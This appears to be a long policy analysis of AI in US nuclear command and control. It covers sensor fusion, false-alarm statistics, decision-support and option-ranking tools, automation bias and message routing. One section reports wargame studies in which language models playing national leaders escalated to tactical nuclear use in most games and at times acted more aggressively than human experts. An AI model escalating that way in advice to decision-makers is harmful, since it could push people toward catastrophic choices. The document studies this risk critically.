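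The most detailed official request is the Defense Innovation Unit's *Space Threat Intelligence Synthesis Engine*, which companies had to answer by September 24, 2026. The unit wants software that fuses radar, video, satellite images and intelligence reports on space and missile threats. It says existing tools have trouble separating objects that are close together. New data should appear on the display within five seconds, and preferably two. Each result should come with a confidence score, the reasoning behind it and a record of where the data came from.

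Whiting says the same sensors support both missile warning and missile defense, so a tool built for defense could end up serving nuclear command, even though that is not the notice's stated purpose. A false track could make a missile defender waste an interceptor, but in a presidential conference it could contribute to a nuclear launch. The notice calls for alerts that can go to an analyst, to a supervisor who can intervene, or directly into an automated process. Automatic alerts may make sense for interceptors, but they would be hard to reconcile with Cotton's pledge to keep a person involved in every action critical to informing the president's decision.

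### From raw readings to an alert

The software must first remove clutter. A conventional program discards anything below a set strength or speed. A machine-learning program can instead learn how clutter tends to behave over time, which lets it keep a faint echo that moves like an aircraft and discard a strong one that moves like rain. The dangerous error is to discard a real object, because the later stages never receive the data.

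The next step is classification. For an infrared detection, the program might use the point's brightness curve and motion to score each of several categories, such as ballistic missile, space rocket, explosion and wildfire. This works best for missiles that have flown often. North Korea displayed a new ICBM, the Hwasong-20, in October 2025, but it had not flown as of Guillot's statement in March 2026, so no one can have recorded its plume in flight. A program that must choose among known types could give a high score to whichever type most resembles such a missile. Adding an "unknown" category helps, but developers then have to decide how unusual a reading must be to belong in it.

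The program must then join the tracks by deciding which reports from different sensors concern the same object. It predicts the object's position from earlier readings and compares that with each new detection. If the infrared track predicts a position to within 20 kilometers, a radar detection 10 kilometers away is a plausible match, while one 200 kilometers away is probably something else. This is easy with one missile, but when ten tracks and ten detections are crowded together, there are 10! = 3,628,800 ways to pair them. Conventional algorithms rule out most of the pairings by distance, and machine learning can add other clues, such as how an object tumbles. The number of incoming missiles is among the first things a president would want to know, and a wrong pairing may cause the program to count one object twice or two objects as one.

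Fusion software also needs a record of which reports share an origin. If two systems pass on the same radar report and the software counts it as two confirmations, its confidence rises without new evidence. A record of each result's sources, which the Defense Innovation Unit demands, would help prevent this.

The final step is to attach a confidence score, which is easy to misread. Suppose developers train a program on equal numbers of simulated attacks and harmless events, and it gives a new event a score of 0.97 for "attack". Even if the score is accurate for the training data, it means only that such readings are about 32 times as common among attacks as among harmless events (0.97 / 0.03). If one event in 10 million is an attack, the chance that this one is an attack is about 32 in 10 million, or roughly 1 in 300,000. To display an accurate probability, the program would have to account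 for how rare attacks are.

### Why most alarms would be false

The rarity of attacks also explains the value of a second sensor. Suppose again, using invented numbers, that one event in 10 million is an attack, and that a sensor detects every attack but misreads 0.1 percent of harmless events as attacks. Although the sensor is right 99.9 percent of the time, in 10 million events it will raise one real alarm and about 10,000 false ones, so only about 1 alarm in 10,000 is real.

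Now add a second sensor that has the same error rate but makes its errors independently. It confirms the real attack and repeats only 0.1 percent of the 10,000 false alarms, which is 10. One of the 11 remaining alarms is real, or about 9 percent. Most of that improvement disappears if the two sensors tend to make the same mistakes:

| Share of the first sensor's false alarms that the second repeats | False alarms that remain | Chance that a double alarm is real |
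|---|---|---|
| 0.1% (independent errors) | 10 | 9% |
| 1% | 100 | 1% |
| 10% | 1,000 | 0.1% |
| 100% | 10,000 | 0.01% |

The main argument against passing both sensors' data through one model is that a flaw in the model could make it classify harmless readings from both as an attack, even though the satellite and the radar work on different physics. The system would nominally have two sources of evidence but could fall anywhere in the lower rows of the table. A safer design would use a separate program to judge each sensor's data and combine the two judgments afterward, though the programs might still share errors if developers trained them on the same simulated attacks.

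At the invented error rate, a single sensor would produce six false alarms a year from 6,000 launches, the number in 2025. Two independent sensors would both produce a false alarm for the same launch about once in 170 years. If the second sensor repeated 10 percent of the first one's errors, this would happen more than once every two years. Actual figures would differ because many launches are short-range and easy to dismiss, while fires and other heat sources add more harmless events.

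The proportion of events that are attacks also varies. In a severe crisis, an analyst might reasonably put it at one in 10,000. An alarm from both sensors would then be real 99 percent of the time if the sensors were independent, but only half the time if they shared 10 percent of their errors. Leaders who wrongly believed the sensors were independent would therefore be far too confident that an attack was real, at a time when one seemed most plausible.

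### The false alarms of 1979 and 1980

On November 9, 1979, displays at NORAD, the Pentagon and Strategic Air Command, which then controlled the bombers and ICBMs, showed a large Soviet missile attack. Fighters and the president's airborne command post took off, the latter without the president aboard. Officers contacted the satellite and radar sites and learned that none had detected a launch. Test data simulating an attack had entered the live warning computers.

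The false alarm of June 3, 1980, had a different cause, a failed chip in the equipment that sent NORAD's warning messages to other command centers. To test the line, that equipment constantly sent messages reporting zero missiles, and the chip replaced some of the zeros with twos. Displays at Strategic Air Command showed two missiles launched from submarines, then many more. The numbers kept changing and differed between command centers. Bomber crews started their engines, but NORAD's own sensor data showed no attack, and the officers concluded that the alarm was false. Engineers traced the fault to the chip after a second false alarm three days later.

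The errors in these cases came from the computers and links that combined sensor data or passed it on, not from the satellites or radars. AI fusion software would be used in that same part of the system. Having two different sensors does not protect against an error that enters after the software has merged their reports. Officers recognized the false alarms because they could check what the sensors themselves showed instead of relying on the merged data.

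A tool that replaced the separate displays with a single picture could remove that check. Keeping the raw reports available is a simple remedy, but it works only if crews have the time and training to use them. Crews may also fail to look at the reports because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking.

Better fusion might also have caught the errors sooner. Agahi points out that AI could look for unusual patterns that indicate a faulty sensor or unreliable data. Missile counts that fluctuate while no radar reports a track are one such pattern. But an ordinary error check on each message could have detected the altered digits, so the events of June 1980 are not a strong argument for machine learning. It would be more useful for faults that nobody has thought to write a rule for.

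In the invented example, two independent sensors leave 10 false alarms for every real one. If a third program, using unrelated evidence, rejected nine of those 10, half of the remaining alarms would be real, up from 9 percent. But if the program also rejected 1 percent of real attacks, it would weaken the "always" half of the always/never standard. It would do less harm if it could only flag an alarm as doubtful and show why, leaving people to decide whether to dismiss the alarm.

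### Scarce data and deliberate deception

Developers have many recorded missile launches to train models on, including large salvos. Iran alone fired more than 500 ballistic missiles during its 12-day war with Israel in 2025, according to Whiting. But these launches are an imperfect guide to a nuclear attack on North America, which might involve hundreds of ICBMs, jammed or blinded satellites, and nuclear explosions that disturb the radars. A model could become very good at recognizing missiles without anyone knowing how it would perform in such an attack.

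Even the false-alarm rate is hard to establish from real events. If a program makes no errors in *n* independent trials, testers can be 95 percent confident only that its true error rate is below about 3/*n*. Showing that the rate is under one in a million therefore takes about three million harmless events without an error, or 500 years of launches at 6,000 a year.

Simulation can supply the millions of missing training examples, and the Defense Innovation Unit favors bidders that can create or use synthetic data. But simulated attacks reflect their designers' assumptions about how an enemy would fight. A model may also learn quirks of the simulator, such as exhaust plumes that are slightly too smooth, and still do well in every test that uses the same simulator. The unit also prefers bidders that can check their models against representative operational cases. These checks should expose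 some of the problems, but they can't include a real attack.

An enemy would also try to fool the software. Missiles can release decoys with their warheads, and in February 2026 the Defense Innovation Unit asked companies for sensors that can tell the two apart, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Pentagon’s Commercial Tech Hub on the Hunt for Missile Tracking Sensors*. Whiting says China has lasers and jammers for use against satellites. A model that works well on clean data may fail when half its inputs are missing, unless developers have trained and tested it for that.

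Some of the training data also comes from missile tests by potential opponents such as Russia, China and North Korea, which decide how those missiles fly. One of them could use an unusual burn pattern in its tests and save the normal pattern for war, though this would make the tests less useful to its own engineers. A conventional library of missile signatures has the same weakness, but an engineer can inspect a stored pattern and widen it. Finding out which features a trained network relies on is much harder.

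Faking a nuclear attack with real rockets could provoke retaliation. An intruder could try to fake one with less risk by altering data, or could make a real attack look like an equipment fault. Separate infrared and radar channels also help here, because an intruder who wants to deceive both has to produce false readings that agree in place and time. If one model handles all the data, corrupting that model may be enough to deceive the system.

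### The evidence grade

Machine learning that fuses sensor data counts as "fielded" in air defense because VanHerck said in 2021 that NORAD's sectors were using Pathfinder. AI for judging missile threats counts as "funded or solicited" because the Defense Innovation Unit issued an invitation to build a specified product.

Machine learning in the missile-warning chain that informs the president is graded only "suggested", because Durham-Ruiz described an aim and Whiting named no tool. Northrop's software would get a higher grade if a responsible official confirmed the work and its place in that chain. The squadron in Colorado already uses FORGE's new processing software in operations, so the grade would rise to "fielded" if the Space Force stated that this software contains machine learning.

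## Preparing options for the president and military planners

Once leaders have a warning, or only a worsening crisis, they need to know what they can do about it. Officials use the phrase "decision support" for software that would help their staffs answer that question. It can refer to at least four tools:

- A status tool reports which missiles, submarines and bombers are ready, and where they are.
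- A summary tool condenses intelligence reports and images about what an opponent is doing.
- An option-building tool matches weapons to targets and drafts or revises a strike plan. This is the adaptive planning that the 2022 Nuclear Posture Review lists among the functions of NC3.
- A prediction tool estimates how an opponent would respond to each option.

Errors in the prediction tool may be harder to catch than errors in the status tool. A bomber's crew will soon report the problem if the status tool lists their broken aircraft as ready, but planners may learn only after the strike that the prediction tool put the chance of nuclear retaliation too low.

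STRATCOM's commanders have clearly named three of the four. In U.S. Strategic Command's *Modernizing the Whole Nuclear Enterprise* (2024), the transcript of a public interview that November, Cotton mentions the status of his forces, surveillance products and his "planning shop". Correll came close to naming the fourth in August 2026 when, according to GovCIO Media, he said AI could provide wargaming systems that quickly model missions. A wargame normally includes an opponent who responds, but modeling a mission may involve only routes, fuel and timing.

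Ordinary software already does some of this work. Saltini and colleagues list systems that continuously track the readiness of nuclear forces, so staff don't have to ask each unit, and command-center software that presents options with their consequences. The evidence for the options software is thin, because they cite a Pentagon group that works on physical security. They also say they inferred parts of their account from public sources.

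### What STRATCOM has said about its tools

The strongest official statement came on October 28, 2024, when Cotton told an audience in Omaha that STRATCOM was developing "AI-enabled human-led decision support tools" to help leaders respond to complex situations when time was short (Cotton, 2024, *2024 Department of Defense Intelligence Information System worldwide conference keynote address*). He added that AI must never make the decisions itself.

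The same speech suggests that the tools still needed work. Cotton complained of incompatible data formats, manual data entry, and long waits for the security approval needed to run software on a military network. Incompatible formats can prevent planning software from reading a bomber wing's readiness report, for example. He said that university research centers working for the Pentagon were helping to make the command's data more accessible, but he did not name a center or a project. He also asked for research into unexpected behavior by AI models and ways AI might enter nuclear decisions indirectly.

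Three weeks later, Cotton gave an example. When told what a president wanted done, he said, he would rather ask for "a couple of minutes" before returning with options than for a couple of hours. He said the faster answer "would be much nicer", which suggests that his staff could not yet provide it. He joked that STRATCOM would never have a WOPR, the computer that nearly starts a nuclear war in the 1983 film *WarGames*, and said he did not mean having a machine present forces to the president.

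Correll kept to the same theme when he took command, speaking of turning "data advantage" into "decision advantage", according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *New STRATCOM Boss Stresses Deterrence in ‘Tech-Saturated’ World*. In August 2026 he predicted that the first country to make full and responsible use of AI in planning, analysis and command would have a "possibly existential" advantage. But he said the United States was "not where we need to be yet" in putting new technology into use, and that too many programs never mature. He also said AI would not replace people for key decisions.

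No public contract ties a company to any of these tools at STRATCOM. Saltini and colleagues think it highly likely that advanced AI is already entering NC3, and they cite OpenAI's and Anthropic's agreements with the government's nuclear weapons laboratories. These agreements are weak evidence that AI is being used for decision support, because the laboratories design and maintain warheads, while STRATCOM plans operations. OpenAI also described its work as reducing the risk of nuclear war and securing nuclear materials.

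Scharre and Depp (2026), in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, judge that the Pentagon is giving nuclear uses of AI lower priority than ordinary planning, intelligence analysis and office work. American forces struck 1,000 targets in Iran in the first 24 hours of their 2026 attack, partly with the help of AI, according to a Washington Post report cited in Georgia Tech's *US Military Leans Into AI for Attack on Iran* (2026). This shows that the military can use AI to prepare large numbers of strikes, but a nuclear option may involve only one target, and most of the difficulty lies in deciding whether to attack it at all.

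### When missiles are already in flight

The value of faster planning depends on how long the other steps take. *How The Military Wants AI To Help Control America's Nuclear Arsenal* (Trevithick, 2025) reports that a president would have tens of minutes at best, and perhaps far less, to choose a response to a missile attack. Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer who studied nuclear command for decades, estimated that ICBMs would leave their silos about five minutes after a president's decision. The table gives a rough estimate of the time left to decide, combining his figure with typical flight times and an assumed five minutes to detect and assess the attack.

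| Step | ICBM from another continent | Missile from a submarine off the coast |
|---|---|---|
| Flight time | 30 minutes | 15 minutes |
| Detecting and assessing the attack | 5 minutes | 5 minutes |
| Sending the order and launching US ICBMs | 5 minutes | 5 minutes |
| Left for reaching the president, the briefing and the decision | 20 minutes | 5 minutes |

Even these figures are generous, because radar cannot confirm an ICBM attack until the missiles come into view. Ronald Reagan wrote in his memoirs that a president would have six minutes to decide.

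Cotton's two hours of planning could not fit into this schedule, so military staffs prepare the main responses to a large attack years ahead, and the president picks one. A tool that cut planning from hours to minutes would therefore save no time during such an attack. A status tool might help a little, for instance by removing any option that depends on a base the attack has already destroyed, because saving even one minute would matter when only five remain.

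The deadline comes from the ICBMs. An attacker knows where the silos are and can destroy the missiles in them, so a president who wants to use those missiles must order the launch before the warheads land. Submarines at sea would probably survive, and a president willing to rely on them could wait for hours. Waiting would give the president far more time than any software could, and would allow people to discover if the warning was false.

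### When the crisis moves slowly

Cotton's example fits a regional war better. Suppose a nuclear-armed country has used one small nuclear weapon against a military base abroad, and the president wants a response that staff have not already prepared. The time until that response takes effect includes both planning and travel.

In a non-nuclear raid in June 2025, B-2 bombers flew for about 18 hours from Missouri to reach their targets in Iran. A submarine's ballistic missile might need 25 minutes to reach its target. The comparison below uses these travel times, assumes that a tool cuts planning from two hours to five minutes, and leaves out the time a president spends deciding.

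| | Bombers, planning by hand | Bombers, faster planning | Missile, planning by hand | Missile, faster planning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planning | 2 hours | 5 minutes | 2 hours | 5 minutes |
| Travel | 18 hours | 18 hours | 25 minutes | 25 minutes |
| Total | 20 hours | 18 hours 5 minutes | 2 hours 25 minutes | 30 minutes |

The tool saves 115 minutes in both cases, which is about 10 percent of the total time for the bombers and 79 percent for the missile.

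The value of saving those 115 minutes depends on the target. An air base does not move, but a mobile missile launcher traveling at 40 kilometers an hour can be 97 kilometers from its last known position after 2 hours 25 minutes, somewhere in a circle of about 29,000 square kilometers. After 30 minutes, the circle covers about 1,300 square kilometers, which is 23 times smaller but still too large to hit without knowing where the launcher is. Faster planning would therefore help against the launcher only if satellites or drones kept tracking it, which would be the harder part of the job.

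Planners can also prepare for regional crises in advance. General Dan Caine, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said after the June 2025 raid that specialists had studied one of the buried Iranian sites for 15 years. The tool would therefore be most useful for a target or restriction that nobody foresaw. For example, a president might accept a plan but want it to avoid a particular country's airspace.

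### How software would build an option

Saltini and colleagues describe a process that starts with a database of possible targets, which analysts keep current with satellite images and other intelligence. An option-building tool would combine this database with the status of American forces, the weather and known air defenses, and would also need the president's objective.

The objective has to become constraints that a computer can apply. "Stop further launches from this base by tonight" might become a list of acceptable targets and an arrival time. Other constraints would cover the range of each weapon, the countries it may not fly over, and the number of civilians at risk. The law of armed conflict also limits the options. The software rejects every option that violates a constraint.

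A strike plan assigns weapons to targets. If each of 10 targets could be attacked with any of five weapons, there are 5¹⁰ = 9,765,625 possible plans. Conventional optimization programs have solved problems of this kind for decades, and an engineer can check that a plan meets its constraints. Machine learning could add estimates that cannot be calculated with a simple formula, such as the chance that a launcher is still where a satellite detected it. A language model could turn the president's words into constraints and the finished plan into a short briefing.

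Turning the president's words into constraints for the software may be the riskiest step. A president might reasonably ask for options that achieve a goal "without widening the war," but no sensor measures that, so someone has to define it for the software. A language model could do so without the staff noticing. One safeguard would be to show the president or a senior adviser the constraints in plain words before anyone reads the plans.

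The tool would then rank the plans that remain. Saltini and colleagues expect the ranking to reflect how threatening a target is, how important it is and where it is now. The tool would revise the list as new intelligence arrived. Officers would see the reasons for each ranking, could override it, and would have to approve any changes.

### How a list steers a choice

Ranking options requires weights, which reflect judgments about what matters. The following example uses invented figures for four ways to stop a missile base from firing again. Each option's score is its chance of success, in percentage points, minus a weight times its chance of provoking nuclear retaliation.

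| Option | Time until it takes effect | Chance of success | Chance of nuclear retaliation | Score with a weight of 0.5 | Score with a weight of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattack | 2 hours | 40% | 2% | 39 | 36 |
| Conventional cruise missiles | 4 hours | 70% | 5% | 67.5 | 60 |
| Conventional bombing | 20 hours | 85% | 5% | 82.5 | 75 |
| One small nuclear weapon | 30 minutes | 95% | 30% | 80 | 35 |

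Conventional bombing ranks first whether the weight on nuclear retaliation is 0.5 or 2. But if the staff enters a six-hour deadline, which rules out the bombers, the nuclear weapon ranks first with a weight of 0.5 and last with a weight of 2. A weight of 0.5 treats nuclear retaliation as half as bad as a failed mission. Few people would defend that if they saw it written down, but a user who sees only the ranked list has no reason to ask about it.

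The deadline has just as much influence. It might reflect solid intelligence that the base will fire again tonight, or it might be a default setting. A good display would show that the best-scoring option failed only because it missed the deadline, so a president could ask whether waiting until tomorrow was possible.

The other options on the list can also influence which one people choose. If the list includes a large nuclear strike, using a single small weapon starts to look like a compromise. Human staffs already use this effect. The New York Times reported in January 2020 that Pentagon officials had included killing the Iranian general Qassem Soleimani among President Trump's options mainly to make the others look reasonable, but Trump chose it. A tool trained on past briefings could reproduce this habit without anyone intending it.

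All four options in the table involve an attack. In written answers to the Senate in 2025, Correll listed the consequences of *not* using strategic forces among the factors that should shape advice to a president. A tool that builds options only by matching weapons to targets would leave out waiting, negotiating or moving forces as a signal, and its users might forget to add them.

For these reasons, human approval at the end of the process is a limited safeguard. *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power*, from INSS, a research institute at the National Defense University, argues that AI filters the information commanders receive and so shapes which options seem feasible to them. *Synthesized Command & Control* (Annett and Giordano, 2026) goes further, arguing that a person asked to approve or veto a particular strike has been brought into the process far too late.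 In the example, people could do more good by checking the weight and the deadline than by approving the top-ranked option.

### Predicting an opponent's response

Today officials form judgments like those behind the retaliation figures in that example partly through wargames. STRATCOM and the Naval War College run one every year in which participants play opponents and allies, according to the U.S. Naval War College's *DEGRE Wargame an "Essential Tool" for Modern Deterrence*.

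In *AI Can Play a Limited but Crucial Role With Nuclear Weapons*, Peters (2026), who works at the Heritage Foundation, a conservative research institute, proposes using AI to forecast how China might respond to a US attack. He would give a model profiles of Chinese leaders, the positions of each side's forces, and an estimate of how much each side has at stake. In his illustration, the United States destroys a Chinese naval base with conventional weapons, and the model estimates a 68 percent chance of large conventional attacks on American bases, a 20 percent chance of no response, a 10 percent chance of a nuclear attack on Guam, and a 2 percent chance of one on Hawaii. He would treat the forecast as one input among several and would not let AI choose targets or courses of action.

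He argues that if AI can predict opponents better than people can, it is irresponsible not to use it. Testing whether it can is difficult. His example puts the total chance of a nuclear response at 12 percent. To tell reliably whether the true figure was 12 or 24 percent, testers would need roughly 70 comparable crises, and no nuclear power has ever destroyed another's major naval base. They could score a model on ordinary diplomatic and military forecasts, and good results would be some reason to trust it. But a model that predicts troop movements well might still predict poorly what a leader who fears losing power will do.

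A false figure can also do more harm than admitting that the answer is unknown. If an adviser says that China would probably not use nuclear weapons, the president may ask why. A figure of 12 percent looks like a measurement, although much of it would come from assumptions about a few people's state of mind.

### What happens when language models play the leaders

Peters also mentions a King's College London study in which AI used nuclear weapons in 95 percent of simulated conflicts. Kenneth Payne published the study, *AI Arms and Influence*, in February 2026. Three language models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, played the leaders of two rival nuclear powers in 21 games totaling 329 turns. On each turn, a model chose from a ladder of actions that ran from surrender to all-out nuclear war and wrote out its reasons.

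At least one side used a tactical nuclear weapon, meant for the battlefield, in 20 of the 21 games. All-out nuclear attacks on cities were rare. No model surrendered or conceded everything its opponent wanted, though models sometimes reduced the level of violence. When threatened, models escalated more often than they complied. GPT-5.2 was restrained in open-ended games but escalated sharply when it had a limited number of turns.

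The 95 percent figure comes from a game in which models chose from a list that included nuclear attacks, in scenarios designed to produce a severe crisis. It does not estimate how often a president with an AI tool would use nuclear weapons. The game had no president, staff or allies, and no real lives were at stake. It also had no comparison group of human players, and people sometimes use nuclear weapons in wargames too. Developers have since released newer models, which may play differently.

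The games are more informative about a prediction tool, because such a tool would have a model play the opponent in much the same way. If models overstate how readily leaders escalate, they could discourage a president from striking by predicting that China would respond with nuclear weapons, or encourage a first strike by predicting that China was about to use them anyway. The effect of deadlines also matters for testing, since a model that seems cautious without a time limit may give quite different answers with one.

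Two earlier studies are useful as history. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues had eight copies of a model run eight imaginary countries. All five models tested escalated at times in ways that were hard to predict, though they rarely launched nuclear attacks. In *Human vs. Machine* (2024), Max Lamparth and colleagues made a better comparison by testing models against human experts. They gave a fictional crisis between the United States and China to 214 national security experts working in teams, and had language models simulate such teams. The models' choices broadly resembled the experts', but differed on particular actions and could be more aggressive.

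In Lamparth's study, describing the simulated players as pacifists or as aggressive sociopaths did not significantly change the models' choices. The profiles of individual leaders that Peters proposes would be of little use if they had as little effect. Newer models may respond more to such descriptions, and this would be easy to test.

None of these experiments gave a tool to a human staff. A more useful experiment would put two groups of planners through the same exercise, one with the tool and one without, and plant a few errors in the tool's output. Researchers could count the options each group considered, time its decisions, and see how many errors the group with the tool caught.

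### Whether people would catch the errors

In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), Linda Skitka and colleagues measured automation bias among students monitoring instruments in a simulated cockpit. When a computer aid failed to point out a problem, students using it noticed the problem 59 percent of the time, compared with 97 percent for students without the aid. When the aid made a recommendation that the instruments plainly contradicted, students followed it about 65 percent of the time.

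If one in 20 plans from a planning tool contained a serious error, reviewers who caught 97 percent of the errors would let through about one bad plan for every 670 reviewed, while reviewers who caught 59 percent would let through about one for every 49. Real planners would not perform exactly like students in a cockpit, but the calculation shows how much a tool's safety depends on the people checking it.

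Colin Holbrook and colleagues (2024) tested a decision closer to a military one in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*. Their 558 participants saw a quick series of images, judged whether a target was an enemy or a civilian, and then heard a robot's answer. The robot's answers were random. When its answer differed from theirs, participants changed their minds about two-thirds of the time, and their accuracy fell from roughly 70 percent to 50 percent.

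Experience with AI may affect how much people rely on it. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn had 9,000 adults in nine countries identify aircraft with advice from a person or an AI system. People with no experience of AI tended to distrust it slightly. Those with a little knowledge relied on it too much, and this overreliance leveled off among those who knew most. If the same pattern holds for military staff, a short introductory course on AI could be worse than no course at all.

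These participants were students and members of the public. Trained officers have stronger reasons to be careful, but they also work under pressure and may have used a tool for years without seeing it fail. In 2003, US Patriot air defense crews in Iraq shot down a British jet and a US Navy jet, killing three airmen. A Pentagon review found that the system had run largely automatically and that the crews' training had taught them to trust its software. The episode shows that military training can produce automation bias as well as prevent it, though it doesn't provide an error rate.

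Time pressure probably makes the problem worse. At the March 2025 panel that Trevithick reported on, Major General Ty Neuman of Air Force Global Strike Command said that AI is only as good as its data, so a human must make sure the data are right. Nobody can do that in two minutes for a plan that draws on thousands of reports. But a planner could check a few facts, such as the three that would change the ranking if they were wrong, and a tool could be designed to point them out.

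### The argument over speed

Neuman called speed "probably the most critical thing" AI could bring to NC3. The best argument for speed is that slow planning favors nuclear weapons, because staffs have already prepared nuclear options in detail and some of the missiles are always ready. A non-nuclear response may need aircraft, ships, cyber units and allied bases under several commands, and the president may run out of time before planners have coordinated them. In the example above, three extra hours of planning would delay the cruise missiles from four hours to seven, past the six-hour deadline, and leave only the cyberattack and the nuclear weapon.

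Correll told the Senate that conventional hypersonic weapons would let the United States deal with distant and urgent threats without using nuclear weapons, and would give planners a wider range of conventional options. Planners would have to prepare plans for those weapons just as quickly. Faster staff work could also give a president more time to ask questions, if the deadline does not change.

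If preparing options takes two hours, the president and advisers may use some of that time to call allies or review new intelligence. They may feel pressure to choose immediately if the options arrive in five minutes. John Shanahan, a retired lieutenant general who led the Pentagon's first AI center, wrote in a passage Peters quotes that the risks of greatly accelerating nuclear decisions probably outweigh the benefits.

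Opponents will also respond to American speed. Correll warned that adversaries could use AI in ways that "compress decision timelines and increase escalation risks", as reported in Breaking Defense's *‘No such thing as a regional conflict anymore,’ STRATCOM chief says* (2026). Chinese or Russian planners could say the same about American AI. If they believe the United States can find one of their mobile launchers and plan a strike on it in minutes, they have a reason to fire it sooner or to let local commanders decide whether to fire.

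The New Republic's *The AI Ghost in the Nuclear War Machine* raises a related danger, that precise AI-assisted intelligence will tempt leaders to try to destroy an opponent's nuclear missiles before launch. It cites admiration for the intelligence behind the 2026 strikes on Iran. The success of those strikes is a poor guide to attacking a nuclear-armed opponent, because Iran had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with, and even one missile that survived an attack could destroy a city. Calabria's *Folly, Persuasion, and Deceit* (2026) warns more generally of a coming crisis of overconfidence in nuclear affairs.

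Much of the disagreement is about who gets the time that a planning tool saves. A tool would save little time in a missile attack, because the plans already exist and the missiles' flight time sets the deadline. In a slower crisis there is a good case for faster planning, particularly for non-nuclear options, provided that leaders use the extra time to question the plans. Exercises could show whether they do. If presidents and commanders just decided two hours earlier, the tool would have removed a pause without adding to their deliberation.

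### The evidence grades

| Tool | Best public evidence | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting force status | Cotton's remark that AI could save time on this; the automated reporting already in use need not involve AI | Suggested |
| Summarizing intelligence | The same remark about surveillance products; ordinary military use in Iran does not show use in nuclear command | Suggested |
| Building or revising strike options | Cotton's October statement that tools were in development, together with his November example | Suggested, and probably in development |
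| Predicting an opponent's response | Correll's remark about wargaming systems; Peters's proposal | Suggested |

Cotton did not say which decision-support tools STRATCOM was developing, so none of the four is graded "said to be in development", though at least one probably deserves to be. The most likely is the option-building tool, because his example three weeks later was about giving a president options quickly. It would move up to "said to be in development" if STRATCOM named the tool or the office building it, and to "funded or solicited" if a budget included a line for its software.

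## Choosing the path for orders and messages

An attack may already have damaged the network that carries the president's order to the crews who will execute it. Major General Ty Neuman has proposed that AI choose the order's path through the network. How much this would help depends largely on whether an order takes one path or many at once.

### How an order reaches the crews

Submarines are the hardest to reach, because seawater blocks most radio signals. Very low frequency (VLF) signals reach some way below the surface, so the Navy broadcasts orders on VLF from shore stations and from E-6B aircraft, which can trail an antenna five miles long. Military Aerospace's *Collins Aerospace to support avionics software cyber security* describes VLF as durable enough to work through nuclear explosions, but slow. The submarine broadcast runs at 50 baud, or 50 signal elements a second. *On the Precipice*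 (Hays 2026) also lists extremely low frequency radio, but the Navy shut down those transmitters in 2004, according to CSIS's *Resilient Communications for Command and Control of Nuclear Forces*.

Missile crews in underground launch control centers can receive orders by cable, radio and satellite. If an attack destroys those centers, an E-6B aircraft can reach the silos directly over an ultra high frequency (UHF) radio link. Bombers in flight depend on radio and satellites. The U.S. Navy's *Exhibit R-2, RDT&E Budget Item Justification* (2018) describes a land network behind all these links that receives, validates, stores and forwards orders to the nuclear forces. Software can do these tasks without AI.

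STRATCOM measures how well the links work. *Analysis of USSTRATCOM SI 526-01* (Hayes, 2026) examines a 2020 STRATCOM instruction that the Nautilus Institute, a security research group, obtained under the Freedom of Information Act. Under the instruction, the UHF link from aircraft to silos is graded on its connectivity over the past year. A score of 99 percent is fully satisfactory, and anything below 96 percent is unacceptable. The services must also estimate the chance that crews will receive a valid order and take every action needed to carry it out in time. The results are classified.

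### One order, many copies

Hays writes that command centers transmit an order simultaneously over UHF radio, VLF radio and satellites. The Navy's relay aircraft use virtually every radio band to give an order the best chance of arriving, according to the Navy's fiscal 2027 budget, quoted in *Navy's New 'Doomsday Plane' Delayed* (Trevithick, 2026). This equipment is heavy, and contractors are having to lighten it to fit the E-130J, the E-6B's smaller replacement. The decision to start production has slipped about a year, to April 2029.

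Neither account lists which links carry every order. The most detailed public description of the procedure is a 1984 paper by Czajkowski and Peri, *Strategic Communications Network Performance Evaluation Model*. It describes a computer simulation that the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory built to model message delivery to submarines. In the simulation, each station that accepts an order sends copies over every type of link it has. The receiving crew can piece together a complete order from several damaged copies. Practice may have changed since then, but the two recent accounts fit the same pattern.

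The reasoning behind it also dates back to at least 1979, when Congress's auditors at the GAO wrote that none of the Navy's peacetime communication links could be counted on to survive a nuclear war, but that there were so many that some might survive.

Sending copies also helps on a single link. Preziotti, Shepperd and Sullivan, in *A Communications Systems Test and Evaluation Program*, described a teletype broadcast that repeated each order three times so that submarine crews could combine the readable parts. If each word has a probability *R* of arriving garbled, the probability that all three copies of it are garbled is *R*³, and the probability that a crew can read a whole order of *N* words is (1 − *R*³)ᴺ. If *R* is 10 percent and the order has 30 words, the crew would get the complete order 4 percent of the time from one copy and 97 percent of the time from three.

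### What Neuman proposed

At the March 2025 panel that Trevithick reported on, Neuman said AI should be able to find the "fastest and most secure pathway" for a message from the president to the "shooter", meaning the forces that would fire the weapon. He argued that a human operator could not do this, because signals would be going in a hundred directions and the operator could not tell which were compromised.

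His caveat that AI is only as good as its data applies here too. If the data are corrupted, he said, people cannot tell whether the output is right, so he wanted a person in the loop to make sure the data being transmitted are "exactly right".

The caveat is a problem for the proposal because an operator who cannot tell which links are compromised also cannot check whether the software has identified them correctly. Authentication codes protect the content of the order but do not verify the choice of path.

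A "compromised" link could also mean one on which an enemy can read messages, alter them, block them, or only detect that one was sent. Encryption and authentication are meant to protect against reading and alteration, and sending another copy on a different link counters blocking. A good choice of path would help with the remaining risk, that a copy sent on a compromised link will warn the enemy that an order is on its way.

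### Finding a path, step by step

Routing software works from a map of the network, in which command centers, satellites, aircraft and crews are points, and the links are lines between them. It could choose a path in four steps:

1. Estimate three numbers for each link: its delay, its chance of delivering a message, and the chance that an enemy has compromised it.
2. Combine the numbers along each path. Delays add up, while chances of delivery multiply. A cable that delivers 95 percent of the time, followed by a radio link that delivers 80 percent of the time, makes a path that delivers 76 percent of the time.
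3. Choose a path. Commanders might set limits, such as a two-minute delay and a 1 percent chance of compromise, and the software would find the path within those limits that is most likely to deliver.
4. Repeat the calculation whenever a link fails or its numbers change.

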